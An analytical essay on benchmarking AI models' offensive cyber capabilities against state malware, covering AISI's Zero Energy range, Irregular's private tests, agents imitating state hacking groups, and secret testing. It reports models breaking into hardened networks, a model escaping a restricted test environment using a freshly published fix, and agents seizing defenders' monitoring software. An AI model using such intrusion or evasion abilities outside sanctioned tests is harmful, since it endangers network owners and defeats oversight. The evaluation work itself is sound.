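Four of the six entries on achievement are observed, but none of the entries on effort are. The three inferred entries on effort come from Symantec and Langner, who did not publish full calculations with them, and Slayton, who had to rely on indirect evidence. More samples would improve the middle column. To fill in the last column, outsiders would need the operation's budgets and staff records, which no known leak has included.

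## Whether open evidence is enough to benchmark AI hacking

Outsiders don't know how long Stuxnet's makers worked on it, so they can't use that time to judge an AI model. But the open record can supply some of the other things a benchmark needs.

### What a benchmark needs

In early 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, was replacing its capture-the-flag challenges with more realistic tests. In these challenges, a player breaks into a server to find a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists the format's weaknesses. Most challenges used only Linux servers, on a network where every machine could connect to all the others. Players scored by finding the text, even if they couldn't have got stolen data out or caused any physical effects. Few challenges had good monitoring, though Ghanem called a model's ability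 to evade it "probably the first thing that I want to check". Players also post their solutions online, where a model may have read them. But public contests do provide a free human baseline, because hundreds of people have tried the same tasks.

These points suggest five requirements, and analyses of state malware meet some of them much better than others.

| Requirement | What the record of state malware supplies | What the tester has to find elsewhere |
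|---|---|---|
| A task | Clear aims, such as raising the pressure in a cascade or falsifying a simulation | The planning and spying that came first |
| A realistic, defended target | Software versions, device layouts and lists of security products to avoid | The people who watched the target, and what would have alarmed them |
| A rule for scoring | An effect to check for | A penalty for getting caught |
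| A human baseline | Kamluk's three weeks on fast16; the computing behind Flame's certificate | The makers' staff, time and failed attempts |
| Answers the model hasn't seen | Almost none, because analysts publish them (Gauss's payload is an exception) | New or secret tasks |

Suppose a tester turns Stuxnet's valve attack into a task. The model gets access to the engineers' network of a simulated plant, and passes if the pressure reaches five times its normal value while the control room operators see nothing odd. The published analyses provide the valve labels, the stage sizes and the trick of replaying 21 seconds of sensor readings. But the tester has to make up how the plant's staff behave, because nobody knows how closely the staff at Natanz watched their gauges. The tester also has to redesign the plant, because the model's training data probably includes descriptions of the real one.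 The finished task therefore shares little with Stuxnet beyond the basic idea of the attack.

The idea is still useful, because someone who had seen only capture-the-flag puzzles might never think to test whether a model can turn a safety system against the plant it protects.

### Zero Energy

AISI now uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network and takes 32 steps. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. A later version of Mythos also solved Cooling Tower, which includes an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

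AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder range. AISI designed the range in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) explains that the network has three separate installations of Active Directory, the Windows system that controls who may log in to what, one each for the company's offices, administrators and researchers. The defences include a dedicated workstation for the most powerful accounts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and protection software on the machines. The models started on a computer with standard hacking tools but no login for the company's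 systems. They had to take control of the research network by recovering the hash of its main administrator's password.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429, and an unrelated fault stopped a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. Twelve successes in 12 runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of the same result.

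Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- **No security team.** The protection software ran automatically, but no person or AI system responded to intrusions.
- **A mistake in the router's settings.** The models could fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, and so reach its central servers without first breaking into the outer machines.
- **Missing protections.** AISI turned off some Windows features, including one that protects login credentials, because they worked badly in the simulation. The software also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.
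- **No safeguards.** AISI switched off the protections that make the public versions refuse hacking tasks.

The lack of a security team matters most for a comparison with states. The makers of Flame and fast16 took great care to stay unnoticed, but a model in Zero Energy had little reason to. The range therefore doesn't measure stealth, which Ghanem wanted to check first. The router mistake is easier to fix. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the next version will test an attacker outside the network separately from one who already has a foothold.

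The task may also have been harder because the network had no real users to trick, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old systems that give attackers an easy way into most companies. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human partner might have improved the results, so AISI considers them a lower bound.

Some news coverage contrasted GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run (5 hours and 18 minutes) with the five months AISI took to build the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares passing a test with building one. To know whether 15 hours is fast, we would need to know how long skilled people take to break into the same network.

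### Irregular's private tests

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, uses real products to make its tests realistic. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the company's FrontierCyber challenges, which use current software and devices with their normal defences in place. Every run begins from the same configuration and has a fixed goal, such as reading another app's files on a phone. Irregular plants no flaws, so a model may have to find a zero-day. Two of Irregular's other test suites cover longer attacks and single skills.

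Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cooperation. The table gives the success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Single tasks: attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
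| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Evasion hardly improved, though almost every other skill did. If this holds for other models, a benchmark without active defenders will make AI look closer to the best state hackers than it is, because it doesn't test evasion, where AI has improved least.

The difficulty levels are Irregular's predictions, and they aren't very accurate. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on Easy challenges than on any other level except Elite. These predictions can't replace a human baseline. Irregular sometimes estimates human effort directly. For example, it thinks an experienced practitioner would typically need several days to find and exploit one of the database flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found.

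The company keeps its tasks private so that models can't learn the answers in training, but answers can still leak when a test uses live software. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol had to escape from a restricted environment. It looked up the environment's source code online and found a fix that the developers had added 55 minutes before the test began. The installed version didn't have the fix yet, so the model used the fix to work out the flaw and had a working exploit within five hours of the fix being added. This is impressive, but finding a flaw is easier when you can see how it was fixed.

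### Agents that imitate state groups

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) used the forensic record more directly. They told AI agents to imitate five known state groups and measured how closely the agents' methods matched the groups' own. The descriptions of the groups came from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods based largely on published reports.

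All the attackers used Claude Opus 4.6. Each faced an AI defender that had 30 minutes to prepare, on one of two commercial ranges, a company network or a military network. The 20 experiments covered every combination of five groups, two ranges and two defender models. The attackers won all 10 experiments on the company network. On the military network, Balassone and colleagues counted nine successful defences and a draw, because barriers between parts of the network kept the attackers out.

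The table covers the company network. Its last column shows how many of the techniques each agent used are in the real group's profile.

| Group imitated | Machines taken from a Claude Opus 4.6 defender | Machines taken from a smaller model | Techniques in the group's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 6 | 12 | 32 of 45 (71%) |
| APT29 | 3 | 6 | 33 of 41 (80%) |
| APT41 | 4 | 11 | 27 of 42 (64%) |
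| APT44 | 2 | 10 | 25 of 42 (60%) |
| Lazarus | 8 | 10 | 21 of 38 (55%) |

Balassone and colleagues go further than their results support when they conclude that individuals with the right models can now operate like state groups. A catalogue of techniques records what a group did but not how well it did it. An entry for spreading by USB stick, for example, would fit both Stuxnet and a student's first worm. Many techniques are also so common that an agent with no assigned group would match some of them.

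The agents also did not behave like careful spies. All five, including the one imitating APT29, a group the researchers describe as ultra-stealthy, began by scanning the network and guessing passwords. On the military network, some agents made more than 50,000 guesses. None deployed custom malware, encrypted its communication with a command server or removed forensic traces, although the catalogue lists such precautions for several of the groups. These precautions helped keep Flame and the Equation Group's tools hidden for years.

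The company network had easy openings too, such as preset passwords on its security tools. In 8 of the 10 experiments there, the agents took over the defenders' monitoring software and used it to control other machines. This was resourceful, and no group's profile had suggested it, so a test with an active defender can reveal behaviour that Zero Energy would miss.

### Where the realism came from

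Governments also use open tests. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, that used ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model must write a working exploit for a known flaw. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, could not run its own code in any of 41 tasks on the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The best comparison models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

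The American defence contractor Booz Allen has published a Cyber Weapon Index, which uses traffic and system logs to score what a model does in a live network, so a model can't raise its score by claiming successes it didn't have.

| Test | Open or commercial inputs | Known input from a security agency |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | Standard Windows systems and defensive practices; construction with a private company | NCSC's advice and review of the security design |
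| FrontierCyber | Products on general sale; Irregular's own expertise | None described |
| Group imitation | A public catalogue; commercial ranges | None described |
| ExploitBench | Known software flaws | None described, though government bodies ran the test |
| Cyber Weapon Index | Real programs and a live Windows network | None described |

Only Zero Energy had known help from a security agency. Its private partner was the American company SpecterOps, which also sells ranges to other customers. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI thanking the company for designing and building AISI's earlier ranges. NCSC's staff may know a lot about how GCHQ's hackers work, but the published accounts describe help with the defences, which an agency can give without revealing any of its tools.

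### Twelve samples out of 405

All these tests take place under controlled conditions. Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, instead collected 405 samples of AI-related malware and checked whether they had appeared on customers' machines. Only 12 (3%) had. Most of the others were demonstrations, security tests or files submitted by researchers.

The 12 samples that had "something to do with AI" can't be counted as 12 cases of AI carrying out an attack. SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* explains that they ranged from ransomware partly written by language models to installers that merely used the name of a popular AI app.

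The count is reasonable evidence that most known AI-linked malware was not in wide use when Unit 42 made it, but it is very weak evidence about elite state use. Unit 42 searched for exact copies of files that somebody had already collected, so it would have missed a tool like DarkUniverse, which was different for each victim. It could also see only machines with its own company's product, which it reports raised an alert for all 12 samples. A state that takes care to avoid such alerts would not show up in the same way.

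A state may also use AI without leaving any sign of it in the malware. If a model finds a flaw and a programmer writes the exploit, the finished file may look just like one made without AI. State tools usually stay hidden for years, and models have been able to do advanced hacking for only about a year. Even if a state began building its best tools with AI in early 2026, we shouldn't expect to have seen many of them by December.

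Ordinary attackers have started to use AI more. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that NCSC had noticed the increase since September. The agency said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the AI agents' tools gave typical attackers no new capability. In *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) reports no increase in zero-day use by September, and thinks opportunistic attackers don't need zero-days while old flaws still work. States have a similar reason to hold back their best tools. We therefore learn more from observed attacks about what attackers currently need than about what they could do with AI.

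### The case that open evidence is enough

A tester can score a break-in without knowing how a state would have done it. For example, OpenAI defines "Critical", the highest level for hacking in its safety framework, without referring to states or secret tools. A model reaches that level if it can develop zero-day exploits for many well-defended, critical systems by itself, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

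The difficulty is deciding what counts as well defended. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the Critical level. But Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings can be right, because the testers used different targets. To settle what "hardened" should mean, the testers would need to list the defences and say how each one worked, which they could do in public.

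Disclosed tools can set a minimum standard. The best-resourced states can do at least what their known tools did, so a model that can't match one of those tools is behind them in that respect. A model that can match it may still be behind, because public evidence doesn't show how much more the states can do.

Comparing a model with the developers of state malware only works if the model starts with about the same information and faces comparable defences. Building a new Stuxnet for an unpatched copy of Windows from 2010 would show very little, because the flaws are in textbooks. In a better task, the model would have to produce a hidden attack on a different, current control system and find out how the plant works. The tester would take the goal from the original tool and make it equally hard to reach.

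A minimum estimate of what state hackers can do is enough for many safety decisions. A company deciding whether to release a model doesn't need to know how good the NSA is. If the model lets anyone with a few hundred dollars do what only governments and their suppliers could do in 2023, that is a strong reason for precautions. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* similarly argues that techniques once associated mainly with top state hackers and other experts, such as finding and exploiting flaws in complex software, are coming within reach of more groups. The public record of state exploits is good enough to support that comparison, but not to show how many of the states' other techniques are spreading.

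Private researchers also explained recovered tools well in the leak tests, so a task based on their work is unlikely to misrepresent the tool. A human baseline taken from their reports is much less reliable.

NCSC can see secret evidence, yet it treated the result of a published test as important, which gives some further support for relying on open evidence. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that the progress of the best models changes the risks for every organisation. Secret information may also have influenced that judgment.

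### The case that it isn't

The public record is about three years behind, even for the newest iPhone attacks that outsiders fully understand. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses old malware as the test itself. It matters much less for FrontierCyber, whose targets are current products, or for Zero Energy, which doesn't copy a particular attack. But our idea of the human attacker is still out of date.

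The open evidence is also incomplete, as the NSA's list of other hackers' tools showed. A test can include a hard problem that no known state tool has solved, but its designers won't know whether an agency solved it years ago. They can rank models against one another but can't say where the best state hackers would place.

Open evidence also leaves out failed attacks, which can make states look more capable than they are. Suppose an agency attacks 20 well-defended networks and gets into four, but outsiders discover only one of the four. They see one impressive success and no failures. An AI model that gets into 12 of 20 similar networks might look unreliable, although it succeeded three times as often as the agency. Undiscovered successes make states look less capable, and outsiders can't tell which bias is larger.

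The record also contains little about operators' day-to-day decisions, such as when to wait, which machine to leave alone and when to give up. The notes that the Shadow Brokers released are a rare exception. These decisions are a large part of stealth. Testers can study them without secret documents by hiring experienced defenders and measuring how long a model evades them, but they wouldn't know how long a state team would evade the same defenders.

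An open test of a model with standard tools may also seriously underestimate what a state could do with the same model. Claude Mythos led Booz Allen's index with 80 points, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 models with 13. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, the ranking no longer held when the company added attack software to the weaker model. A state would presumably add far better tools, including its own unpublished exploits and the servers it already controls. Outsiders can't correct this underestimate by building a harder range, which is probably the best argument for secret testing.

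Finally, a test based on known attacks may be too easy for the strongest models. If models get full marks, the test can't distinguish a good hacker from an exceptional one. This has already happened to tests unrelated to state malware. Scores on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" its newest tests the first time and that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

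The low ceiling is mostly a design problem. Irregular's Elite challenges use ordinary products, and they were still unsolved after its test of GPT-6 Astra. But without outside information, nobody can say whether a state team would find them easy, hard or impossible.

### What classified access would add

US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models, according to *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026). RAND's interviews about undisclosed state attacks offer some support for classified benchmarking.

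Few people have publicly argued for or against classified access in detail. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, is one of the harshest critics of open tests. Constantin reports that Slater's AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that his team had dismissed the benchmarks as "useless" by late 2025. But Slater's reported complaint is that the tests are too easy, and a harder public test would address that, at least for a while.

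AISI builds realistic systems partly because it doesn't know exactly where malicious users get stuck. Ghanem said that testers should also get that information if they could do so easily, and that realistic ranges were probably the best approach without it. In this view, evidence about real attackers is useful but not essential.

An agency could compare a model with its own hackers' records. It could also give the model the agency's private tools, which would address the problem in Booz Allen's results. It would still know much less about its rivals than about its own hackers, since even the NSA's list covered only tools the NSA had noticed.

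Other researchers can't check a classified score, look for mistakes like the one in Zero Energy's router, or repeat the test on a new model. They would have to trust an agency that may want to use the same model for its own operations. Using real tools in a test also gives them another chance to leak, which can do serious damage, as it did with the Shadow Brokers' files.

Agencies could release some useful information without releasing their tools. Their hackers could attack Zero Energy under the same conditions as the models and publish only their success rate and median time. That would provide a human baseline, which malware can't. Former agency staff could do something similar, and some already work for private companies, though their skills may be out of date. An agency might refuse even this, because rivals could learn from a published time how good its people are. If it agreed, it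 would have an incentive to use a weaker team for the same reason.
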